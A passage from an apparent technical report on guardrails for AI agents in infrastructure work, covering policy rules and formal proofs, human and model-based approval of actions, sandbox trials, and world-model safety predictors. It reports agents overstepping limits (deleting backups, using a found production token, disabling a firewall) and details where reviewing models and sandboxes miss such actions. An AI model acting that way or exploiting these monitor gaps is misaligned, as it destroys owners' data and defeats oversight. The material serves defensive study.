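Rules can miss harmful actions that nobody anticipated. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space. It finds a nearly full backup volume with a directory called "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the database's only active restore points. The agent had permission, and the command matched the approved patterns. A rule protecting that directory would have prevented the deletion, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

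A gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and sent its request to Railway. A gateway rule would have helped only if something also blocked the agent from contacting Railway directly.

Many developers write their rules as plain instructions to the agent, as PocketOS did. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file for Claude Code, and estimates how many the product's built-in controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, well above what human labels supported. The classifier often counted a rule as enforceable when a permission setting could block a command or file but could not express the rule's full condition. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because the pattern doesn't inspect a file's contents.

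### Rules about a sequence of actions

AgentCore's original rules evaluate each call separately. In August 2026, AWS added rules that also depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. Owners write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number. Each call may be acceptable on its own, but a Dogwood rule can require the two account numbers to match. Other rules can set the order of steps, require a recorded human approval, or keep a running total.

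For the shop, a useful rule might be the following, in plain English instead of Dogwood code:

```
Deny DeleteDatabase unless, in the last 10 minutes of this session,
CreateSnapshot succeeded for the same database.
```

This rule would block the command until the agent had made a snapshot of `shop-main`. It specifies "the same database" because otherwise a snapshot of `shop-copy` would satisfy it. It includes a time limit because a snapshot made at 9 a.m. would lack the orders that arrive before a deletion at 5 p.m.

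The rule works on AWS because snapshots that a customer makes by hand survive the database's deletion. At Railway in April 2026, an agent could have followed a similar rule and still lost the data, because Railway deleted a volume's backups along with the volume. Per-session limits are also weak. If a rule allows one new stack per session, an agent that starts a new session every hour can still create a stack every hour.

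### What a formal proof covers

People make mistakes when they write rules. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds to customers who are in both the gold and platinum tiers, which is impossible, so it permits nothing. Cedar Analysis, a program that finds such errors, turns rules into logical formulas. For any request x:

allowed(x) = permit(x) and not forbid(x)

To test whether the shop's rules protect `shop-main`, a program called a solver looks for a request that satisfies this:

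allowed(x) and x deletes `shop-main`

If the solver shows that no such request exists, it has proved that the rules never allow that deletion. The proof gives more assurance than testing a thousand requests because it also covers requests that nobody thought to test.

The same method can compare two versions of a rule. AWS describes a bulk discount that excluded limited-edition products. Someone then changed the exclusion to cover only orders of more than 200 units, so the discount now applies to an order for 73 limited-edition items. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive, even though the added condition makes them look stricter.

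AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to an agent's whole set of permissions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works. A language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts and for ways to reach resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox enforces the approved rules and, by default, denies access to every tool and network address.

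According to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for permissions that are dangerous in combination. Suppose the shop's agent may edit labels and may delete any database with the label "test". Each permission seems reasonable, but together they let the agent relabel `shop-main` as "test" and delete it. Finding that path before the agent runs would improve on checking each permission separately.

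Some descriptions of Greenlight make stronger claims. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) writes about "unbreakable rules" and verifying that agents will never overstep their boundaries. Wheatley also attributes to AWS the idea that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any situation. That is a poor description of a proof, which has to cover all the scenarios in its model. In *AWS re:Invent takeaways*, Faye (2026) reports that the analyst John Furrier, whose programme was a paid media partner of the event, called Greenlight the week's most important launch.

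Suppose Greenlight proves that the shop's agent can never delete `shop-main`. If the agent can also send database queries, it can still empty every table. The agent would have obeyed the rule, which covers only deleting the database, but the orders the owner wanted to keep would be gone.

The proof also depends on assumptions, which Dickson credits AWS with documenting openly. The analysis assumes that tools report their results correctly, so if a snapshot tool wrongly returns "success", the agent may delete a database that has no copy. A rule for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, so a rule about databases labeled "production" would miss one labeled "prod". The permission check covers a particular gateway and doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one. Some checks end without an answer. Dickson concludes that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent,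 but not that the rules are right.

Writing the right rules takes human work. AWS documentation for a related service warns that contradictory documents may not translate cleanly into logic. Sysdesign-wiki's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026) summarises an interview in which Cook, of Amazon, pointed to "how difficult it is for groups of people to agree on rules". The shop's engineer and owner might well disagree about when a test database becomes "old". Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told consulting firms that customers "need your help" to put Greenlight and AWS's other new tools into practice.

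Dickson recommends running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would block. He also advises keeping a person involved in any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable.

### Approval by a person

A person can use facts that no tool supplies. The shop's owner knows what "the old database" meant and would probably recognise the name `shop-main`. Grigorev knew roughly how many resources he needed, so he noticed that his first plan was far too long. A program could have made that comparison only if he had given it the expected number.

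Approval takes time, though, and agents can ask for it often. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds, the owner spends 50 minutes a day answering. If the owner is asleep, the agent may sit idle for hours. Wheatley reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since a second model took over routine approvals.

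The other objection is that users may approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were harmless.

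Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the model allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

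Anthropic sells the product that this result favours, and the testers risked little because they worked in an environment set up for the study. People would probably read a request more carefully if they received only one a month and it would delete their own company's database. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but much weaker evidence against asking them to approve a few important ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

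Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, because people also reject a plan when they prefer another design. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they review a whole plan.

### Review by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may run. By 12 November 2026, this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Actions that only read files skip the review, as do edits inside the project's folder. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's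 instructions.

The review first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then a second stage reasons more carefully about anything the first has flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones, meaning dangerous actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With both stages, the model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

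In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

The shop's request could cause the same mistake. The reviewing model would receive "delete the old database" and the command naming `shop-main`, but not the list of databases with their creation dates. Its instructions favour blocking the command, because the owner never named a database. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user says "cancel my job" and the reviewer blocks the agent from deleting whichever job has the closest name. But the reviewer could still take the owner's request as consent to delete `shop-main`.

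BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that focused on requests like this. The test used 128 scenarios based on four operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, with varying degrees of vagueness and risk. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the reviewing model, which allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the other 160.

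The 17% and 81% figures come from different sets of actions, so they do not directly contradict each other. The testers chose difficult scenarios, and another Claude model labeled most of the actions as safe or unsafe, with some human checking. Anthropic's own set contains actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it may leave out subtle ones that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little context about the environment. Both conditions are common in infrastructure work.

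### Review by a panel of models

Semantic Quorum Assurance, proposed by He and Yu, uses several reviewing models instead of one. An agent submits a proposed change together with the evidence it used. Models from different families, with roles such as security auditor and database administrator, each vote to approve or reject it. The reviewers also receive a read-only copy of relevant system data, so the model acting as database administrator could check whether customers were using `shop-main`. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and certain roles can veto them. A separate gate checks the signed votes before it carries out the change.

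A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each of two reviewers wrongly approves a share p of unsafe changes, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both will approve the same unsafe change with this probability:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

He and Yu found that a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes. At that rate, two reviewers would both approve 3.4% of unsafe changes if their errors were unrelated, and 11.0% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the figure would be 18.5%, so the second reviewer would add nothing. Models with similar training data can easily miss the same problems, so He and Yu require different model families.

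In He and Yu's test of their own system on 500 invented scenarios involving Kubernetes, databases and permissions, the panel reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% to 0.3%. The median delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which is much faster than waiting for a person. The safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, so the 0.3% figure may not apply to an instruction like "delete the old database". Adding reviewers can't settle what the owner meant by "old" if the data they receive doesn't include the answer, but the agent can ask the owner which database to delete.

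## Trying a change in a copy of the system

The gates in the previous section judge an action from its text and from whatever data the reviewers receive. An agent can also run the action somewhere harmless first and look at the result:

1. Copy the system, or build a model of it.
2. Run the proposed action there.
3. Compare the result with what the owner wanted.
4. Carry out the action on the real system, revise it or drop it.

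Engineers call an isolated copy or stand-in of this kind a sandbox. In the notation of the first section, the agent runs a on a copy of s and uses the outcome as its estimate of s'. The estimate can be wrong wherever the copy differs from s. Some copies run the real software, and others calculate the outcome from fixed rules or equations. (Learned simulators, which estimate outcomes from training data, come in the next section.)

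Step 3 needs an expected result to compare against. If the shop's agent runs its command to delete `shop-main` in a copy, the deletion will succeed there, just as it would in production. The trial reveals the mistake only if someone has written a check such as "yesterday's orders are still in the database". Even a correct result helps only if the agent acts on it. A later section examines this through an experiment with sandbox-verified predictions.

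### Staging accounts and database branches

A staging account is a separate cloud account that holds a copy of the production system, usually a smaller one. With infrastructure as code, an engineer can build the copy from the same files as production. The agent applies its change there, and a test program places an order and checks that the order arrives. At the prices used earlier, one server and one database for the shop cost about $0.165 an hour together, so a two-hour trial costs 33 cents and a permanent staging copy about $120 a month, excluding storage.

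This trial would reveal the data loss caused by the one-word encryption edit, but only if the staging database already exists, is unencrypted and contains some orders. Terraform would then replace it with an empty one, and a count of the orders would return zero. If the agent builds a fresh staging account from the edited files, there is no old database to replace, so the trial would not reveal the problem.

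A small copy also doesn't show how long a change will take on the real system. PostgreSQL, a database program, can build an index to speed up searches of 1,000 test orders in a fraction of a second. On 20 million real orders, the same command may run for minutes, and by default it blocks new orders until it finishes.

Some database services get around the shortage of data with branches. *BranchBench* (2026), a set of tests for such services, defines a branch as a named, isolated state that starts from a parent database and can then change independently. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, creates branches by copy-on-write, so a new branch points to the same stored data as its parent. When the agent changes a block of data, the service writes a new block for the branch and leaves the parent's block unchanged. If the shop's database holds 50 gigabytes and the trial changes one gigabyte, the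 branch takes up about one extra gigabyte.

For example, the owner may ask the agent to delete customers who haven't ordered for five years. The agent runs the command on a branch and counts the rows in every table before and after. The customer table shrinks as expected, but so does the order table, because the database deletes a customer's orders along with the customer. The accountant still needs those orders, so the agent can throw the branch away and write a command that keeps them.

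Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. Existing services can be too limited or too slow for heavy branching. In a 1,000-step search described in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Neon completed only 3% of the steps because it limits the number of simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL, another database that supports branching, completed 17% before a two-hour time limit because reads slowed as branches accumulated. These limits matter for an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives, but checking one proposed deletion takes only one branch.

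*BranchBench* assumes that nobody else is using the database, which is rarely true of a live shop. If 30 orders arrive during a ten-minute trial, replacing the real database with the branch would erase them. The agent instead has to run the tested command again on the live data, which has changed since the trial began. A branch also covers only the database's contents, so it can't show what happens to backups when an agent deletes the server.

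### Calculating where a network will send traffic

Copying a large company network would require thousands of routers, the machines that pass data packets towards their destination. Batfish, an open-source tool, instead reads the routers' configuration files and calculates where packets would go. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) explains Batfish with an example based on a real university network. The version below is simplified and recast as an agent's proposal.

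Three routers, n1, n2 and n3, are each linked to the other two. n2 also connects directly to a private network, 10.0.0.0/24. Traffic from an outside provider enters at n3, and the operators want to keep it out of the private network. The agent proposes a rule on n3 that drops every packet for 10.0.0.0/24. The rule keeps the provider out, but n3 announces its fixed routes to the other routers with a metric of 10, the same metric n2 uses to announce the private network.

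Batfish handles the proposal in four stages:

1. It translates each configuration file into a common format.
2. It simulates the announcements between routers until no router's table changes any more.
3. It searches the resulting tables for a packet that breaks a required property, such as "n1 can always reach the private network".
4. It traces that packet and shows which routes and rules it matched.

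The result would look roughly like this:

```
n1's routes to 10.0.0.0/24
  before the change:  via n2, cost 10
  after the change:   via n2, cost 10
                      via n3, cost 10

packet sent via n2:   delivered
packet sent via n3:   dropped by the new rule
```

Routers normally split traffic between routes of equal cost, so some of n1's connections would now fail. Fogel and colleagues note that a retry often takes the other route and succeeds, so users would notice only occasional trouble. The new rule looks correct on its own because the fault arises only when it combines with two older lines in different files.

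If n3 announces the route at a cost of 20 instead, n1 will use only n2, and the check passes. But if the link between n1 and n2 then breaks, n1 has to send its packets through n3, which drops them all. Batfish would find this only in a run that includes the broken link. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues point out in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (2017) that each run covers at most one combination of failures and outside announcements. A network with 40 links has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of working and broken links. Testing one broken link at a time takes only 40 extra runs, but it misses faults that appear only when two links are broken at once.

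Each run is fast. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish took five minutes on a laptop to load the files, calculate the tables and answer 100 questions about reachability for a network of 2,735 devices with nearly 16 million routes. The paper also describes an engineer who wanted to change how a network connected to its provider and expected to edit two routers. After several rounds in Batfish, the engineer found that ten routers needed editing.

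The calculation is accurate only if Batfish correctly models how each manufacturer's routers behave. Brown and colleagues found that most errors came from situations that manufacturers don't document, such as a setting that refers to an undefined list. They now compare the model with recordings from real router software every day. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried Batfish on 1,500 of Google's router configurations, and it could not process any of them because they used unsupported features. Google's network is unusually complicated, so a smaller company may not have this problem.

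### Running the routers' real software

Krentsel and colleagues propose full emulation, which runs the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary computers. The emulator loads the proposed configurations, waits until the routers have finished exchanging announcements, and copies their forwarding tables. Batfish then uses those tables to search for rule-breaking packets, as before. Starting the emulated routers takes a few minutes to tens of minutes, but later changes are much faster.

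Emulation can find faults that a calculated model can't. At Google, one manufacturer's router once sent an unusual but valid announcement that crashed another manufacturer's software and caused a partial outage. In a model written from the official rules, the announcement would have been harmless.

Emulated routers lack the special chips that real routers use to forward packets, so they don't reliably show how fast the real network would be. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes emulated links that carried far less traffic than their set limit because of how the emulator handled large packets. Some emulators also replace the manufacturer's software with an open-source router. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) notes that Cisco-style commands don't translate one-to-one into that software, so an engineer has to check the translation before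 trusting the trial.

### Agents that test network changes

Someone still has to decide which properties to check. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a project of the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, uses language-model agents to decide this. The agents read a description of the change, plan tests and run them, mostly in Batfish. They work on a digital twin, a model that software keeps up to date with data from the real system.

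The main test had eight kinds of change, each in a sound and a broken version. Using GPT-4o, a very old model by late 2026, Aether blocked 94% of the broken changes and took under four minutes on average. Its precision was 0.64, so about 64% of the changes it blocked were broken. Since half the changes in the test were sound, it must also have blocked about half of those. It did worst on a faulty backup route, which it caught 60% of the time. Like the weakness in the three-router network, that fault has no effect until something else fails.

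Auge and colleagues then replayed two changes that had caused real incidents, using a 25-router laboratory replica of a provider's network. Aether rejected the broken version every time. Most of its false alarms came from an agent that wrote faulty database queries or misread the results, so a better language model might reduce them even if the network model stayed the same.

### Power grids

Grid operators rely on calculation because a failed experiment could cut off a city. A power-flow calculation takes the layout of the grid, the output of each power station and the demand at each point, and works out how much power each line will carry. In the simplest version, called DC power flow, the flow on a line is:

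flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

Here b measures how easily the line carries power, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. The program finds the angles at which supply and demand balance everywhere, then calculates the flow on each line and compares it with that line's limit.

For example, three identical lines join a power station A, a substation B and a city C in a triangle. The city needs 90 megawatts, and each line can carry 100. The path through B has two lines instead of one, so it carries 30 megawatts, half as much as the direct line's 60. An agent proposes to switch off the direct line for maintenance. All 90 megawatts then flow through B, which is within each line's limit, so the action passes.

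But before the switch, the city could have lost any one line without a blackout, and now losing either remaining line would cause one. Operators look for this weakness with a contingency check, often called N-1, which repeats the calculation with each component removed in turn. In *GridMind* (2025), a language model starts these calculations and ranks the weak points, while a conventional program does the arithmetic.

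*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that uses DC power flow to check commands from language-model agents. The agent has no direct access to the controls. A program applies each proposed command to a model of the current grid and releases the command only if the modeled grid stays connected and within its limits. Otherwise, the program takes no action on the grid and passes the case to a person.

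In Rafy's test on a standard 14-point grid, 421 of 500 commands proposed under simulated attack were unsafe. A check that each command was correctly formatted let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none of the unsafe commands, and it processed most commands in under half a millisecond. However, the commands came from a random generator, not a language model. The test also used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to decide which to release, so, as Rafy acknowledges, the result shows that the program follows its own rules.

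Rafy's other test is more informative, because the real grid differed from the model. When the demand at each point was up to 20% above or below the measured value, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%, and even a 5% overstatement let 10.24% through. Errors in demand partly cancel out, but every overstated limit makes the grid look safer than it is. In the triangle, a line with a recorded limit of 100 megawatts and a true limit of 80 would pass the check and then overload.

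*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on simulated power grids with faults such as overloaded lines. The models could switch lines, add batteries or reduce demand. A program ran each model's plan on a copy of the grid, repeated the power-flow calculation and undid the plan if the grid had not improved. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repaired every grid, while the two smallest repaired 63% and 44%. The grids had at most 69 connection points, and the simulation added batteries instantly, whereas a real operator would have to deliver and connect them.

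TwinGridShield has no N-1 check, and Zhang and colleagues describe none for Grid-Agent, so both would probably approve switching off the direct line in the triangle. Rafy's grid has only 20 lines, so the check would need 20 more calculations, which would take a few milliseconds at the measured speed.

DC power flow also ignores voltage, so finding a voltage problem requires a fuller calculation, known as AC power flow. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnects a line in a simulated grid, finds that the voltage has risen too high at two points, and lowers the generators' settings.

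*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The language model may run approved analyses freely, but any action with side effects needs an operator's approval, whatever the calculation predicts. This rule held in all 1,416 test runs. The program also copies numbers from the simulator straight into the answer. Without these controls, only 39.2% of the model's answers had numbers that the simulator's results supported. An operator who reads only the model's summary can therefore be misled even when the trial itself is sound.

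### What the copies leave out

| | Real load | Full data | Outside services | Permissions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging account | Test traffic only | Often a small sample | Test versions, if they exist | Often broader than in production | Hours or days |
| Database branch | Usually no other users | Complete when the branch starts | Absent | Those inside the database only | Minutes, while the original moves on |
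| Calculated network | No traffic | Configuration files | Announcements the user supplies | Absent | The settled state only |
| Power-flow calculation | One moment's demand | Recorded limits and measurements | Neighbouring grids, if someone models them | Absent | No sudden swings or delays |

A change that succeeds in a trial can stop partway in production if the agent's permissions differ. If the agent can both delete and create databases in staging but can only delete them in production, the encryption edit will finish in the trial, but on the real system it will stop after deleting the database. The length of the trial matters most for costs and slow faults. A ten-minute trial won't show that a log file will fill the disk after three weeks, or that nobody will remember to delete a $73-a-month server.

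Outside services are hard to copy because other companies run them. The shop's payment company may offer a test version that approves every card, so the trial won't show how the website handles a refusal. Connecting the copy to the real service can affect real customers. If staging contains their addresses and can send email, a test of the delivery system could send thousands of people false shipping notices.

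### When the copy is connected to the real system

A trial is safe only if the action can't affect anything outside the copy. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the PocketOS agent was working in staging but had found a token that worked on production. Staging therefore needs its own account and credentials, and the machine running the agent should hold no other credentials.

Network connections can also break isolation. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected some of its test environments to the open internet, although the models in them had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Telling an agent this can make a failure of isolation more dangerous, because an agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones has less reason to be careful with them.

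A program can test the sandbox's isolation before the agent starts. From inside the sandbox, it tries to open a public web page and to list production resources with every credential it can find. Both attempts should fail. If the trial needs an outside service, the owner can allow that one address and block the rest. The program should repeat the test before each session, because somebody may have changed the network or left a new key in a file.

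## Language models that predict what an action will do

A trial needs a copy of the system, which an agent may not have or have time to build. A language model can instead predict an action's effects from a description of the system, without running anything. Researchers call a model used this way a world model, because it predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and a proposed action.

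Batfish and the power-flow programs predict an action's effects using rules that people wrote. A world model instead learns from examples, such as manuals, forum posts and records of earlier agent runs. It can therefore make predictions about almost any system, even one that has no simulator, but they aren't guaranteed to be right.

### Predict, check and revise

When a world model serves as a guardrail, it also receives the owner's safety rules. In the notation of the first section, where o is what the agent can see and a is the proposed action:

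(o, a, rules) → predicted outcome, broken rules, reason

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use much the same form in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, whose results come in the next section. A gate then admits the action or sends it back:

```
repeat at most 3 times:
    the agent proposes an action
    the world model predicts the outcome, the broken rules and the reason
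    if there are no broken rules:
        run the action and stop
    otherwise:
        give the prediction and the reason to the agent
ask a person
```

Suppose the shop's owner has one rule, "never lose customers' orders", and the agent is about to apply the one-word encryption edit to `shop-main`.

1. The agent proposes to apply the edit. The world model predicts that Terraform will destroy the database and create an empty one, because AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this kind. That breaks the rule, so the gate sends the edit back.
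2. The agent proposes to take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it, create a new database from the copy and switch the website over. The world model predicts that customers will keep placing orders in the old database after the snapshot, and that the new one will lack them. The gate sends this back too.
3. The agent adds a step that stops the website from taking orders before the snapshot. The world model finds no broken rule, and the gate admits the plan.

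A Terraform plan would have shown the replacement in the first round but not the missing orders in the second. But the example works only because the model is right about AWS. If it wrongly predicted that AWS would encrypt the database in place, it would list no broken rules, and the gate would allow the edit, which would destroy the orders. An owner can reduce this risk by giving the world model the Terraform plan as part of o. The plan shows whether Terraform will replace the database, so the model only has to predict what the plan leaves out.

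The reviewing models described earlier judge whether an action is acceptable. A world model also has to predict what the action will do, so the owner can later compare the prediction with the actual result.

### Sending a risky action back with a reason

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a loop of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the case that motivated their work, an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's own version of Python to get the code running. The project works, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

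At each step, SafePred's world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect, such as whether the action will create an obstacle that nobody can undo. It doesn't simulate each later step, because the simulated screen would drift further from the real one with each one.

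The world model then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed function turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the reason, revises its overall plan and proposes another action.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On WASP, a set of 84 tasks on websites that contain hidden hostile instructions, SafePred raised compliance (the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules) from 54.8% to 97.6% and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that judges only the current step, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% task success. On OS-Harm, a set of 100 desktop tasks, SafePred raised compliance from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%.

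The WASP attacks cause harm immediately, so they don't test long-range prediction. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. Without any guardrail, the agent obeyed the rules in 41 of these. SafePred corrected the other three, as did a general safety instruction in the agent's prompt, but with that instruction the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

The paper reports a 35.0% task success rate for SafePred on the 44 tasks, which is the same as its overall score and doesn't match any whole number of tasks. The paper's other figures imply 11 successes, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. The direct evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks.

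SafePred also raised average token use per task from about 133,000 to 248,000, and average time from 79 seconds to 233. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller version, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. It reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, but its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### Taking dangerous tools away

A guardrail can also let a risky step go ahead and then limit what the agent can do next. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, put a world model on the server that supplies an agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol. When the agent requests a tool call, the model predicts the resulting state and puts it in one of three classes:

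- **Safe:** no available action can lead to disaster from there.
- **Critical:** nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available action could cause a disaster.
- **Unsafe:** the disaster has happened or is now unavoidable.

The server blocks a call that would lead to an unsafe state. If the state is critical, the server runs the call but removes the dangerous tools from the list that the agent receives for its next step.

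Suppose the shop's agent asks for administrator access to `shop-main` so it can measure each table's size. The access does no damage by itself, but it would let the agent delete the database. SafeMCP could grant the access but hide the deletion tool, and the agent could still measure the tables. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent with administrator access turns off a firewall to avoid losing its connection. When the server hides that tool, the agent opens only the ports it needs.

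This works only if each tool has a fairly narrow function. AWS's `call_aws` covers more than 15,000 operations, so hiding it would leave the agent able to do almost nothing, while showing it would keep every dangerous operation available. The shop would need separate tools for reading, creating and deleting.

Wang and colleagues trained SafeMCP from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in three stages. The model first learned to predict the results of tool calls and to find the unsafe steps in recorded runs. It then trained on 2,000 worked examples, split equally among the three classes. The last stage rewarded it for naming the right class and listing the right tools to remove, with partial credit for a nearly correct list. Without the partial credit, the guardrail became too cautious, and an agent's average score on harmless requests fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

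One of the test sets, ToolEmu, had 144 instructions that were vague or easy to misunderstand, so an agent might cause harm in carrying them out. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while the useful-work score fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and useful work fell from 0.54 to 0.42. An earlier guardrail, RL-Guard, did almost as well with Claude (0.94 and 0.39) but allowed much less useful work with GPT-4o. Both models are old by late 2026.

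A language model simulates the tools in ToolEmu by making up their output. Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from ToolEmu and from another of their test sets, so SafeMCP may have learned partly to predict another language model's made-up output. A real cloud provider has its own rules, and some of them surprise people, such as deleting the backups along with the data.

### Training the forecast and the verdict together

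A forecast can be accurate and still not help anyone judge an action. "The agent will run Terraform, and Terraform will report success" is a correct forecast for the encryption edit, but it omits the empty database. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training one model, Vanguard, both to forecast and to judge.

Vanguard reads the run so far and writes a short factual summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads its own summary and labels the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". During training, it writes eight forecasts for each example and makes eight judgments from each forecast. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, a forecast earns:

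reward = ½ × similarity to the true continuation + ½ × share of correct judgments

Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8 but leads to 3 correct judgments out of 8, for a score of about 0.59. Another has a similarity of 0.6 but leads to 6 correct judgments out of 8, for a score of about 0.68. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though it matches the true continuation less closely.

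The 75,180 training examples come from simulated runs. Language models wrote the tasks, acted as the agent and simulated the tools' output. GPT-5.5 then labelled each partial run and summarised what came next.

Xiong and colleagues tested Vanguard on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. The table shows the share of test cases that ended in harm.

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Best of six other defences | Vanguard |
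|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 32.3% | 7.5% |

On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, the agent succeeded 68.0% of the time both with and without Vanguard. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, where harm often comes from a plan's delayed consequences, the kind of risk a forecast should help with most. Each result comes from a single training run and a single evaluation, so small differences may be due to chance.

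Another test separated the effect of Vanguard's forecasts from that of its judgment. With Vanguard, an average of 7.2% of cases across three of the benchmarks ended in harm. The figure rose to 12.3% when Vanguard had to judge without writing a forecast, and fell to 5.2% when it received a summary of what actually happened next. Better prediction alone would therefore not have prevented most of the remaining failures.

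Vanguard did much worse when it could see only the early part of a run. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of cases ended in harm when it saw the first quarter of each run, and 27.9% when it saw the first half. If an agent deleted a database in its third step, Vanguard would have little information from which to predict the deletion.

In these tests, only the label "unsafe" stopped the agent. An owner could also require approval for every "potentially unsafe" deletion, but this would cause more interruptions.

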